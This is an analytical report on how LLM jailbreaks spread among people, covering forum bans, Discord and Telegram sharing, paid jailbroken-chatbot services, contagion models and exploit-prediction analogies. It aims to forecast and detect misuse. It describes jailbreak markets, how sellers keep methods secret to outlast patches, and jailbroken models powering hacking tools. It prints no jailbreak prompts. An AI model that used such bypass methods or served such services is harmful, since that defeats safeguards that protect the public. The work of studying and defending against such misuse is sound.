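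A finding of no misuse is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations were reviewed. If reviewers find no successful jailbreaks in a random sample of n conversations, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. For a sample of 10,000, that limit is 0.03%, which would still allow up to 300 successes per million conversations. The limit also assumes that reviewers would recognise every success. If they relied on software similar to the classifiers, they could miss the same jailbreaks the classifiers missed.

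A count of flagged requests would not measure the effect of the claims either. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests, and the version it added before 1 July catches more. Flags could therefore have risen in July without any increase in attempts. To measure the effect, Anthropic would need to apply one fixed test to conversations from before and after the suspension, and report how many accounts tried each technique and how many succeeded.

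## Forum bans, private channels and paid jailbreaks

Researchers outside AI companies depend on public posts, and they lost one of their main sources on 18 December 2025, when Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Shen and colleagues had found 225 jailbreaks there two years earlier. According to the technology news site PiunikaWeb, the forum had more than 229,000 users and received no warning. Visitors now saw only a notice that the forum had broken Rule 8, which usually covers interference with the normal use of Reddit, with no explanation of what it had done.

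### Where the users went

PiunikaWeb reported that Discord servers were filling up with the forum's former users and that some people were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms, but it gave no figures for either. It also didn't say whether the 229,000 were members or recent visitors, and Reddit had stopped displaying member counts three months earlier. If they were members, the forum had grown 17-fold since Shen and colleagues studied it.

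Growth on Discord would be a poor measure of how many people moved. If a server with 2,000 members doubled in size after the ban, it would have taken in fewer than 1% of the forum's users.

A ban can also reduce measured exposure without reducing use. Suppose 1,000 people use a jailbreak every week and have all saved a copy. Removing the original forum post ends its views, but those people can keep using the jailbreak. Their use might fall later if the AI company blocks it and they can't find a replacement.

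PiunikaWeb also reported that X's terms would forbid jailbreaking from 15 January 2026. The change did not end public discussion of jailbreaks on X, where Pliny claimed five months later to have jailbroken Fable 5.

### What earlier Reddit bans did to Voat

The best measurements of where people go after a ban come from a different kind of community. Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues studied four Reddit bans between 2015 and 2020 in *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025). Users of the banned forums harassed fat people, spread conspiracy theories or supported Donald Trump. Many of them moved to Voat, a similar site with looser rules, where the researchers examined six general-interest communities on subjects such as gaming and technology.

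Active users in these communities peaked at 11,267 just after the first ban, then settled at 2,000 to 3,000. The average toxicity score of their posts doubled between late 2015 and mid-2018. Newcomers rarely became central members, but in most periods they made up 60% to 80% of active users.

If jailbreakers behave similarly, a surge on Discord just after a ban will overstate how many people stay. Tomašević and colleagues could not follow individuals from one site to the other, so some of those who left Voat may have returned to other parts of Reddit instead of giving up. Some newcomers may never have used a banned forum. The researchers call their results descriptive rather than causal.

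The later bans are probably the closer parallel. Voat already had communities for the QAnon conspiracy theory by 2018, and people who arrived after Reddit's QAnon ban gathered mostly in those. Jailbreakers also had another place to gather, because Discord was already the largest source of jailbreaks in *PrompTrend*'s collection from early 2025. Reddit's ban of the jailbreak forum may therefore have strengthened groups that were already difficult to observe.

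The comparison has limits. Researchers could count Voat's active users because the site was public, but they can't do that on closed Discord servers. People also went to Voat for continuing conversation, whereas someone with a working jailbreak may not need a community until it fails. And we can't infer from the rise in toxicity whether Discord users began to share more dangerous jailbreaks.

### Discord, Telegram and criminal forums

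People seem to use different platforms for different purposes. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a threat intelligence provider, said that people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. He said they also use X for promotion, though he called this more a subjective interpretation than a finding from data. The article gives no counts for any of the platforms.

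If this description is right, adding up posts from all four platforms would not measure exposure. One 4chan post might reach thousands of newcomers, ten Discord posts might be drafts by the same three people, and a Telegram post might advertise a jailbreak that nobody buys.

Old posts add to the confusion because they can keep advertising a jailbreak long after it has stopped working. Stevens reports in *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* that Bitsight found jailbreak activity on forums, GitHub and Telegram and in direct messages between July 2025 and July 2026. One forum post was still advertising a free ChatGPT jailbreak from 2023. Bitsight sells threat intelligence, so it has an interest in showing that the threat is widespread.

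ZeroFox, which also sells threat intelligence, looked for jailbreaks of Fable 5 in the week after its release. It reports in *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* that it found no Fable 5 jailbreaks offered on Telegram, only jailbreaks for older models. But on 10 June, a dark-web forum user claimed to have bypassed Fable 5 and posted what was supposedly the complete jailbreak. ZeroFox doesn't report whether it worked. Readers of that forum had about two days to try it before Anthropic suspended the model, and a count of views on Pliny's post would not have included them.

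The strongest evidence about criminal forums comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, and read several thousand discussions about AI. Jailbreaking was still a major topic in the first half of 2026, but users had found it increasingly hard to get working methods since late 2024. These methods usually lasted a few days to a week. Some users had turned to jailbreaks for models they could run offline. No company can patch a user's offline copy, but these models were generally slower and less capable.

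Such short lifetimes matter for models with a delayed class. If people wait ten days on average before trying a jailbreak that works for only five, about 39% of them try it before it stops working. The SEIR model would count everyone in the group as an eventual adopter.

These forums are also better evidence of what people talk about than of what they do. Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether jailbroken services were useful for crime. They acknowledge that the people who use AI most effectively may have reasons to keep quiet. But they argue that anyone with a method that worked could gain status and customers by demonstrating it, so the lack of demonstrations is some evidence that successes were rare.

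*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of a dark-web fraud forum, found a similar gap. Of more than 1,000 mentions of AI, only eight concerned carrying out a fraud or extracting the money. Fraudsters may seldom use AI at those stages, or may seldom discuss it. The study covers AI in general, so it can't show how often a jailbreak was involved.

### From free guides to paid services

The first academic study of malicious chatbot services, *Malla* (2024), found them on nine underground marketplaces at prices from $5 to $199. Hughes and colleagues note that the 212 services in the study relied on only eight underlying services. The number of services was therefore much larger than the number of independent ways around safeguards, and fixing one underlying service could have disrupted dozens of sellers at once.

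One seller began by giving jailbreaks away. Maor (2026), in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*, describes the Russian-speaking developer whose hacking tool used jailbroken Claude models. In March 2026, the developer posted a free guide on a cybercrime forum, saying this was a way for a newcomer to earn trust. In June, the developer returned with a tool that scans websites for weaknesses, offered free access to the first 50 testers and asked for partners to help make money from it.

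A rumour model would treat the developer as a spreader in March and might count the move to selling in June as a loss of interest. Maor works for Cato Networks, which sells network security. The article presents the case as an early example of a trend, but it describes only one developer and gives no evidence that anyone had yet paid for the tool.

Other services don't require buyers to know anyone on a forum. The chatbot that resold jailbroken access to Grok was on the open web and indexed by Google, and Todd reports that it publicly listed five price tiers. Sophos, a security company, found another subscription service on a hacking forum. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude. Its customers would not appear in a count of jailbreak users, even if they used it for the same purposes.

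Some paid services deliver little of what they advertise. *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (Коммерсантъ, 2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the leaked code of a supposed hacking AI, which the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University analysed. The service had more than 4,000 registered users, about 200 of whom had paid. It ran an ordinary open model with instructions to pretend that it had no restrictions, and its answers mostly summarised public articles. Hughes and colleagues also saw scams offering fake access to Claude rise notably in 2026.

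Adverts are weak evidence of misuse because they show what people offer or request, not what they obtain. In another Russian article, *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* (Третьяк, 2026), the security company RED Security reports, based on more than 700,000 adverts, that demand for AI tools for attacks and fraud rose about fivefold in a year. That figure covers much more than jailbreaks. Hughes and colleagues found that discussion of specialised criminal chatbots had fallen since early 2024.

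Prices might be more informative. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the price of services that make abusive images could indicate how well safeguards are working, since people will pay more for something they can't easily do themselves. The Russian prices, $60 to $700, are higher than those in *Malla*, which would be consistent with improved safeguards. But the two price ranges cover different products, and the leaked service shows that sellers can charge for a bypass they don't have.

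### Why sellers limit sharing

A person who posts a jailbreak for recognition benefits from a large audience. A seller also wants customers, but each additional user may lead the developer to patch the jailbreak sooner.

Suppose each user adds 0.1% a day to the rate at which the AI company finds and blocks a jailbreak, and each customer pays $1 a day. With ten customers, the jailbreak lasts 100 days on average and earns $1,000. With 100 customers, it lasts ten days and also earns $1,000, so the seller gains nothing by turning customers away. But if the text leaks and 900 other people use it for free, it lasts one day on average and earns $100, even if all 100 customers keep paying.

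The seller therefore mainly wants to keep the method secret. Selling access to a chatbot does this better than selling the prompt, because customers never see the prompt and can't pass it on. Customers also have reasons to keep quiet, such as avoiding police attention or competition from other criminals.

If sellers give away older jailbreaks to attract customers and keep the best ones to sell, tests of prompts from public collections will underestimate what paying customers can do.

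### Adding closed groups and buyers to a model

To describe closed groups and sales, a modeller needs to extend the SIR model to at least two linked populations and add a purchase route. Let group 1 be the users of public forums and group 2 the members of closed ones. For the public group:

- dS₁/dt = −S₁(β₁₁I₁/N₁ + β₁₂I₂/N₂) − aS₁
- dI₁/dt = S₁(β₁₁I₁/N₁ + β₁₂I₂/N₂) − γ₁I₁

Here β₁₁ is the rate of spread within public forums, β₁₂ is the rate at which jailbreaks leak into them from closed groups, and a is the rate at which people buy access. The closed group has the same two equations with its own rates, β₂₂, β₂₁ and γ₂. If both groups buy at the same rate and customers cancel at the rate c, the number of buyers, B, follows:

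dB/dt = a(S₁ + S₂) − cB

B appears in none of the other equations because buyers recruit nobody. This differs from the Bass model, in which people who adopt because of a broadcast then influence others.

The model has eight rates, plus unknown population sizes and starting numbers. Public posts provide information only about I₁, which makes the identifiability problem much worse than in a one-population model. If nothing leaks out of the closed group, β₁₂ is zero and the public equations contain no terms from that group, so the public curve is the same whether the group has 100 members or 100,000. If jailbreaks leak, they may take months to do so, as with the prompt family that Discord users held back in 2023.

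Purchases are almost as hard to detect, because they affect the public curve only by removing people who might otherwise have shared the jailbreak. If 500 people in a public population of 100,000 buy access, the pool shrinks by 0.5%, too little to detect in a record of a few dozen posters. Yet those buyers could account for most of the harm. Suppose one in ten buyers does harm, and 1,000 other people try the jailbreak after seeing a post, of whom one does harm. Then 50 of the 51 harmful users would be buyers.

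Sales can even end public spread if they attract the people who would have shared the jailbreak most. If each poster recruits 1.2 others on average, the jailbreak spreads. If a third of those recruits buy access instead of posting, the number falls to 0.8 and public sharing dies out, although just as many people adopt the jailbreak at first. A ban, a patch or loss of interest could produce the same decline.

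Buyers might also recommend a service to friends. The service would then spread from person to person without the seller sharing the jailbreak itself, and B would need its own contagion term.

The Russian leak provides rare data on the purchase route. About one registered user in 20 paid, but the leak doesn't show how many people saw the adverts and never registered, so the purchase rate can't be calculated from it.

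Sellers may have much better records. Okta, which sells login security, found more than half a dozen services advertising illicit access to AI models. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that the operator of one of these services could see every prompt its customers sent. Such an operator could count jailbreak attempts and successes but has little reason to publish the counts. The AI company may see the same prompts, but if a reseller sends them all through a few accounts, 200 customers could look like a few very active users.

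## The cases compared, and whether exposure forecasts misuse

None of the cases from 2023 to 2026 has a complete set of counts, from people who saw a jailbreak to people who used it to do harm.

| Case | What was counted | Exposure | Sharing | Attempts | Misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts shared in 2023 | Posts, accounts and dates | Forum membership only | Yes | No | No |
| JailbreakChat, 2023 | Votes | No | No | Implied by some votes | No |
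| Public chatbot conversations | Toxic requests and answers | No | No | Roughly | Toxic answers, but not what followed |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | Images and public requests | A few view counts | Partly, since each request showed others the method | In samples | In samples |
| Fable 5 claims, June 2026 | Claims and news stories | Of the claims, not of a method | Of the claims | By Anthropic only | By Anthropic only |
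| Reddit's forum ban, December 2025 | Size of the forum before the ban | Roughly, until the ban | No | No | No |

Most of the clear starts and stops came from decisions by companies or a government.

| Case | What started the rise | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts shared in 2023 | ChatGPT's release, then new prompt families | Unclear: an update stopped many from working, but some families had already disappeared |
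| JailbreakChat, 2023 | Unclear, because the published benchmark omits early votes | Unclear |
| Public chatbot conversations | No clear rise in attempts | Toxic answers fell in June 2023, probably because of model updates |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | A new editing feature and Elon Musk's post | A limit to paying users, then probably new safeguards |
| Fable 5 claims, June 2026 | The release, a public claim and the government's order | The model's suspension, then a new classifier |
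| Reddit's forum ban, December 2025 | Unknown | The ban, which ended only the public activity |

### Which assumptions hold in which case

Every contagion model assumes that people pick something up from one another. This assumption is most plausible for the 2023 prompts, because people copied and reworded each other's texts. It also fits some of the Grok requests, but it fits the Fable 5 claims poorly, because people who had no contact with a spreader learned of them from news stories.

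The assumption that people mix evenly fails in every case where it could be checked. The jailbreaks in *Do Anything Now* took weeks to reach websites, and some Discord users deliberately kept theirs off public platforms. The assumption that all spreaders are alike also fails, because in both the 2023 prompts and the later Grok sample, about 80% of people appeared only once, while a small group accounted for much of the activity.

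Constant rates are a reasonable assumption only between interventions such as the November 2023 update to GPT-3.5.

Fable 5's suspension caused the clearest delay of any case, but it ended for everyone on the same day, which the SEIR model can't reproduce. Modelling any of the cases requires a class of people who see a jailbreak and never share it, but nobody has measured the size of that class. There is no clear evidence of stifling in any case.

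*Evaluating Moderation in Online Social Network* (2025) criticises the SEIZ model for leaving out moderation and differences between users. It adds a moderator who warns people about toxic posts and, in one version, tailors the warnings to each user. The extended model might describe a well-moderated forum, but it doesn't represent an update to the AI model.

The Grok wave before X's restrictions is probably the best setting for a simple model, because it involved one product, public requests and very large numbers. Even there, the surviving totals are consistent with either a broadcast reaching many people at once or people imitating each other.

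### The nearest published fit

No published study appears to have fitted a compartmental model to the spread of jailbreaks among people, though some work has modelled related subjects. COSMOS's *Research Spotlight Information Diffusion as Contagion* (2024) reports that the SEIZ model tracked political narratives on YouTube better than the SIR model. *A Generalized Hacker Dynamics Model with Nonlinear Incidence* (2026) sorts internet users into three classes to study the influence of malicious hackers. *A Network Epidemic Model for Online Community Commissioning Data* (2017) fitted an epidemic model to online campaigns. The model reproduced one campaign's early growth better than its slow final phase.

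The closest fit comes from a study of Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 where every account belongs to an AI agent. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) tracks mentions of prompt injection there, among other topics. Prompt injection is a way of making an agent ignore its instructions. It is related to jailbreaking but usually targets someone else's agent.

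They used the SIS model and treated each of the site's communities as one individual. A community becomes infected when an agent there mentions a topic, and susceptible again when the discussion stops. In a steady state, new infections balance recoveries, which makes the infected share f equal to 1 − 1/R₀. Rearranging gives:

R₀ = 1/(1 − f)

Zerhoudi and colleagues, however, used the share of agents that had ever mentioned the topic as f, instead of the share of communities discussing it at one time. For prompt injection this was 1,586 of 18,350 agents, or 8.6%, which gives an R₀ of 1.09. The formula gives a value above 1 for any topic that even one agent mentions, as they acknowledge, so it can't show whether a topic has passed the epidemic threshold.

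They also report that no group of topics had an R₀ below 1 even when they cut transmission by 70%. But R₀ is proportional to the contact rate, so a cut of only 30% should have taken the riskiest group from 1.26 to 0.88. Their figures instead match a calculation that applies the cut to f and puts the smaller f back into the formula. The result can't fall below 1 however large the cut is.

The timing test is more informative. It shuffled the timestamps of the mentions 1,000 times to estimate what chance alone would produce. Mentions of harmless and dual-use skills, such as programming tools and trading, showed patterns that chance would rarely produce. Mentions in the risky group, which includes prompt injection, showed no such patterns. Agents may have raised the risky topics independently because their owners had given them similar instructions.

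### From exposure to misuse

Even a perfect model of exposure would leave most of the forecast to other quantities. With repeated use included, the expected number of misuse events is:

V × t × s × h × u

V is the number of people exposed to a usable jailbreak, and t, s and h are again the shares who try it, who succeed and who have harmful aims. The new factor, u, is the average number of harmful uses per harmful user.

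The following figures are an illustration, not estimates for any real jailbreak.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who try | 1% | 1% |
| Chance it works | 2% | 50% |
| Share with harmful aims | 1% | 10% |
| Harmful users | 2 | 500 |

The two results differ by a factor of 250, although exposure is the same. If each harmful user acts once in the low case and 34 times in the high case, the range widens to between 2 and 17,000 misuse events. The figure of 34 is the average for the nine most active users in the later Grok sample.

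Small numbers add further uncertainty. If the expected number of harmful users is two and they act independently, there is still about a 14% chance of having none. Even a forecaster who knew every rate exactly would often be wrong about a single jailbreak, so they would have to be judged on many.

The formula is easy to misapply, because multiplying the number of people who try a jailbreak by their average success rate and by the share with harmful aims gives the number of successful harmful users only if those users succeed as often as everybody else. Suppose that 10,000 people try a jailbreak and 100 of them have harmful aims. The other 9,900 each try once, with a 2% chance of success, so 198 succeed. The 100 keep trying until each has a 50% chance of success, so 50 succeed. The average success rate for all 10,000 is about 2.5%, which suggests that two or three of the harmful users succeeded,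 when 50 actually did.

A count of misuse events also treats them as equally serious. If 499 people each cause $100 of damage and one causes $1 million, that one person causes 95% of the total. Skilled attackers may be the people who avoid public forums, so a forecast could get the number of misuse events nearly right while missing most of the harm.

### Why past rates go out of date

Past rates are useful for forecasting misuse only while they stay steady. In the illustration, a patch cuts a jailbreak's success rate from 50% to 2%, so a forecaster who kept using the rate learned before the patch would overestimate misuse 25-fold.

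A patch changes who keeps trying a jailbreak as well as how often it works. Casual users give up first, so harmful users may make up a larger share of those who remain. News of the patch may also stop people from trying, or lead them to look for new wording. These effects partly offset one another, and exposure counts don't measure any of them.

A new model's release can raise the number of jailbreak attempts and lower their success rate in the same week, as people retry old jailbreaks to see which still work.

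The audience for a jailbreak also changes. Its first viewers, on a specialist forum, are much more likely to try it than people who later read about it in a newspaper, so the share who try it can fall even without a patch.

### Forecasting attacks from tweets

Researchers who forecast attacks on software face a similar problem, but they have records of what happened afterwards. Most known software flaws never lead to an attack. Each publicly reported flaw gets a number in a shared list called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so researchers can easily tell when people on different sites are discussing the same flaw.

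Sabottke, Suciu and Dumitras (2015), in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of Social Media*, tried to predict attacks from Twitter. Over a year from February 2014, they collected 287,717 tweets that named a CVE number, which gave them 5,865 newly disclosed flaws to study. Signatures that the security company Symantec used to recognise attacks showed that attackers had exploited 77 of those flaws, or 1.3%. The signatures didn't cover every exploited flaw, particularly in software that Symantec's products didn't protect.

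They trained a classifier on 67 features, including 31 keywords, tweet and retweet counts, account details, and information from vulnerability databases. Two measures describe how well it worked: precision, the share of flagged flaws that attackers exploited, and recall, the share of exploited flaws that the classifier flagged.

Flagging flaws by their standard severity score never reached even 9% precision. In a simulation that fed in tweets one at a time, the classifier reached 45% precision and gave a median warning of two days before Symantec's first evidence of an attack. Sabottke and colleagues favoured precision over recall, so the classifier missed more exploited flaws than it might have. It flagged Heartbleed, a notorious flaw in encryption software, three hours after the first tweet. In about a fifth of cases it could not give early warning, because the first tweet came after Symantec's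 attack signature.

In their totals, 24 flaws received more than 1,000 tweets each, and attackers exploited 11 of them. A rule that flagged these 24 on tweet counts alone would have had a precision of 46%, about 35 times the overall exploitation rate of 1.3%. But it would have found only 11 of the 77 exploited flaws, a recall of 14%. Nearly half of the exploited flaws had fewer than 50 tweets. The counts cover the whole year, so some tweets were probably reactions to attacks that had already begun, and the rule would have done worse as a forecast.

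Bullough, Yanchenko and colleagues (2017) argued in *Predicting Exploitation of Disclosed Software Vulnerabilities Using Open-source Data* that such studies made prediction look easier than it was. One problem was that researchers split their data at random, so a classifier could learn from December's flaws and then be tested on flaws from the previous June. Sabottke and colleagues had acknowledged this problem and explained that one year of data was too little to avoid it.

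| How the classifier was tested | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random division of the data | 74% | 65% |
| Trained on earlier flaws, tested on later ones | 47% | 34% |
| Tested only on flaws with no exploit before disclosure | 17% | 3% |

The last row is the most relevant to forecasting, because many exploits appeared before the flaw was officially published. Looking up those exploits in a database would have found 59% of all the exploited flaws, with no false alarms and without any prediction.

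Bullough and colleagues also found that tweets predicted exploits no better than the official descriptions of the flaws. This does not quite refute the earlier result, because Bullough and colleagues were predicting whether someone would publish demonstration code, while Sabottke and colleagues were predicting real attacks. Tweets may be more useful for predicting one than the other.

### The Exploit Prediction Scoring System

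Security teams now have a much larger forecasting system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS). Every day it estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit each published flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international association of security teams, publishes the scores. It does not release the underlying data or the model, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), but anyone can check the scores against later events.

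*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of EPSS, which combines many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. The researchers trained it on data up to October 2022, including attacks recorded by sensors on company networks, and tested it on data from December 2022. Empirical Security, the company that develops EPSS, explains in *Introducing EPSS v4* that the fourth version appeared in March 2025 with data on malware and on mentions from hundreds of websites.

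| Method | Source | Share of flaws flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of at least 9.7 out of 10 | Jacobs and colleagues | 13.7% | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| EPSS version 3 | Jacobs and colleagues | 3.5% | 78.5% | 67.8% |
| Severity of at least 7 | Empirical Security | 50.7% | 6% | 74.6% |
| EPSS version 4 | Empirical Security | 6% | 47% | About 75% |

The fourth version's lower precision doesn't mean it was worse, because the two tests used different thresholds and different records of attacks. The third version had become slightly less accurate over its two years in use. The fifth came out on 15 June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* gives it a score of 0.633, compared with 0.514 for the fourth on the same data, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.025.

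Mention counts play a modest part. Only three of the third version's 1,477 features came from Twitter, and these counted original tweets about a flaw in the past 7, 30 and 90 days. Published exploit code was the most influential type of information. The most influential single feature was the number of references in a flaw's official record, which also measures attention, though from people who had documented the flaw in some way.

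A forecast can score well largely because many attacks are already under way. Attackers tried to exploit nearly 8,000 flaws in December 2022, out of 12,243 with any recorded attack since mid-2016. Predicting that every previously attacked flaw would be attacked again that month would therefore have had a precision of about 65%. It would have missed only the flaws attacked for the first time, which were about 2% of the flaws attacked that month if December was an average month for new targets. Most defenders could not have made this prediction, because the records belonged to the companies that ran the sensors, but an AI company forecasting misuse of its own model would have the equivalent records.

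Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder test. They took new flaws 30 days after publication, excluded those the US government already listed as exploited, and selected the top 5% by each method. They then checked which flaws joined the government's list over the next 180 days. Of the flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, 40 joined the list. EPSS's top 5% included 16 of them and the severity score's included 5, while a random 5% would have included about 2. Of the flaws published in the first quarter of 2026, 11 joined the list, with 3 in EPSS's top 5% and 4 in the severity score's. Even in 2025, fewer than one in 100 of the flaws in EPSS's top 5% reached the list, partly because the list is much narrower than the sensor data.

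Daily updates to EPSS scores help. One flaw published in December 2025 had a score of 3.5% after a week and 63.8% after 30 days, and it joined the list in March. But attackers sometimes exploit a flaw before its score can be updated. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) found that 42% of flaws exploited within a day had EPSS scores below 10%.

### What carries over to jailbreaks

The software results suggest that attention is useful evidence but not enough by itself. EPSS does well because it combines attention with signs that an attack is practical, such as working code. For a jailbreak, the equivalent signs would be whether its full text is public and how often it succeeds in tests on the current model.

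However, jailbreaks differ from software flaws in ways that make them harder to forecast. They have no shared numbering system, so a forecaster must first decide which posts are about the same jailbreak. They also tend to stop working sooner. Jacobs and colleagues cite research in which companies fixed a median of only 15.5% of their open software flaws a month, which would leave about half unfixed after four months. A company that hosts its own model can patch it for all users on the same day. On criminal forums, working jailbreaks usually lasted a week or less, so a jailbreak would often stop working before the end of a 30-day forecast.

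Even EPSS doesn't forecast harm, because it counts any recorded attempt to exploit a flaw, whether or not the attempt succeeds. It also can't separate attackers from researchers, although Jacobs and colleagues believe researchers account for little of the activity. A similar forecast for jailbreaks would predict attempts, and someone would still have to estimate how many succeeded and what people did with the results.

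EPSS was trained on 6.4 million dated records of exploitation. No similar records are public for jailbreaks, so Piet and colleagues had to simulate jailbreak use.

### A fair test

Testing whether exposure forecasts misuse requires at least one AI company to take part, since only the companies can count misuse of the models they host. Each case would be one prompt family on one model. Researchers would add it from the day its first public copy appeared, whether or not it spread, because including only famous jailbreaks would leave out the misuse that came from obscure ones.

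Three days later, the forecasters would record the views, posts and votes so far, forecast how many accounts will misuse the jailbreak over the next two weeks, and give a dated copy of their forecasts to a third party. They could fit their models only to earlier jailbreaks, which would avoid the problem that Bullough and colleagues identified.

The company would then count those accounts. It would need a fixed rule for recognising reworded versions, a detection method that stayed the same throughout, and reviewers who did not know the forecasts. Counting attempts and successes separately would show where a forecast had gone wrong. For example, an SEIZ model might predict attempts well and mispredict successes only because a patch had changed the success rate.

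The forecasts should also have to beat some simple rivals.

| Rival | What it assumes | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | Misuse continues at its latest rate | Exposure can predict a change in misuse |
| Trend line | The latest rise or fall continues | Exposure adds to what recent misuse already shows |
| Bass model, fitted to early misuse | A broadcast and imitation drive adoption | Extra classes, such as sceptics, are worth including |
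| Success rate in tests | Jailbreaks that work better lead to more misuse | Exposure adds to a laboratory test |

Suppose 4 accounts misused a jailbreak one week and 8 the next. For the third week, repeating the last value gives a forecast of 8, and extending the trend line gives 12. A contagion model that predicts 16 is useful only if its forecasts are closer to the actual counts than these simpler ones, on average across many jailbreaks.

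The choice of score matters because most jailbreaks will probably lead to little or no misuse. If 5% lead to misuse, a forecaster who always says "none" is right 95% of the time. One alternative to counting correct forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, with 1 for misuse and 0 for none. Lower is better, but a score is only informative when compared with a baseline. EPSS version 3 scored 0.016, while giving every flaw the same 4% probability would have scored about 0.04.

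Another option is to count how many misused jailbreaks appear in each method's top 5%, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did for software flaws. They also show why a test needs a rule for ties. In their 2026 sample, 589 of the 758 places on the severity list went to flaws with the same score, so the list could have included anywhere from one to five correct selections, depending on which tied flaws were chosen. Jailbreaks with only two or three votes each would cause the same problem.

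Patches are harder to deal with. A company that sees an alarming forecast may fix the jailbreak, and the forecast will then look wrong because the company acted on it. Bullough and colleagues raise a similar point about attackers, who may switch to targets that the forecasts rate as safe. Leaving a dangerous jailbreak working for the sake of an experiment would be irresponsible. The company could instead keep the forecasts from its response team, patch as usual, and compare them with misuse only up to the date of the patch. It could still count attempts after that.

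The test would also have to be large. With 200 prompt families and a 5% rate of misuse, a method would have only ten cases to find. If it found four of them, its true recall could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%. To get enough cases, several companies might have to pool their results, or one might have to run the test for years, during which the models and their safeguards would change.

### Exposure as an early alarm

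Exposure counts are more promising for deciding which jailbreaks to test first than for predicting the number of misuse events. For choosing what to test, they only have to pick out dangerous jailbreaks more often than chance would, and a false alarm wastes a few tests at most.

Suppose 200 jailbreaks appear in a month, ten of them would lead to misuse, and a company has time to examine ten thoroughly. Choosing at random would find one of the dangerous ten every two months on average. A ranking as good as that of EPSS in 2025, which placed 40% of the targets in its top 5%, would find four a month. Ranking by exposure alone would probably do worse, since EPSS uses much more information, but finding even two a month would be four times as many as random choice would find.

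Public posts can also appear well before official reports. *STINER* (2026), a system that extracts information about cyber threats from X, detected a surge of posts about the ransomware group SafePay in mid-May 2025, six to seven weeks before the EU's cybersecurity agency identified the group as a rising threat in its report on that quarter. Much of this lead comes from the agency's timetable, because the quarter ended six to seven weeks after the surge. The posts were also about victims the group claimed to have attacked already, so they were valuable as early notice of harm that had begun, but not as a forecast.

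Anyone who relied on such an alarm would have to expect manipulation. Sabottke and colleagues found sellers offering 15,000 fake Twitter accounts for less than $300. In their simulations, an attacker could cut the classifier's precision to about 20% by using fake accounts to imitate the usual pattern of discussion. A seller of jailbreaks might similarly promote a useless one to keep testers busy. But fake accounts can't delete genuine posts, so discounting new or suspicious accounts would limit the damage.

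Once a company has tested a jailbreak, it should stop ranking it by exposure alone. If the same share of viewers tried each, a jailbreak with 100,000 views and a 1% success rate would produce fewer successes than one with 5,000 views and a 50% success rate. The company could then rank a jailbreak higher if the answers it produces would help someone do serious harm. It would also make sense to reserve some tests for jailbreaks with hardly any views, including those found in private channels, because an alarm based on public attention will miss them.
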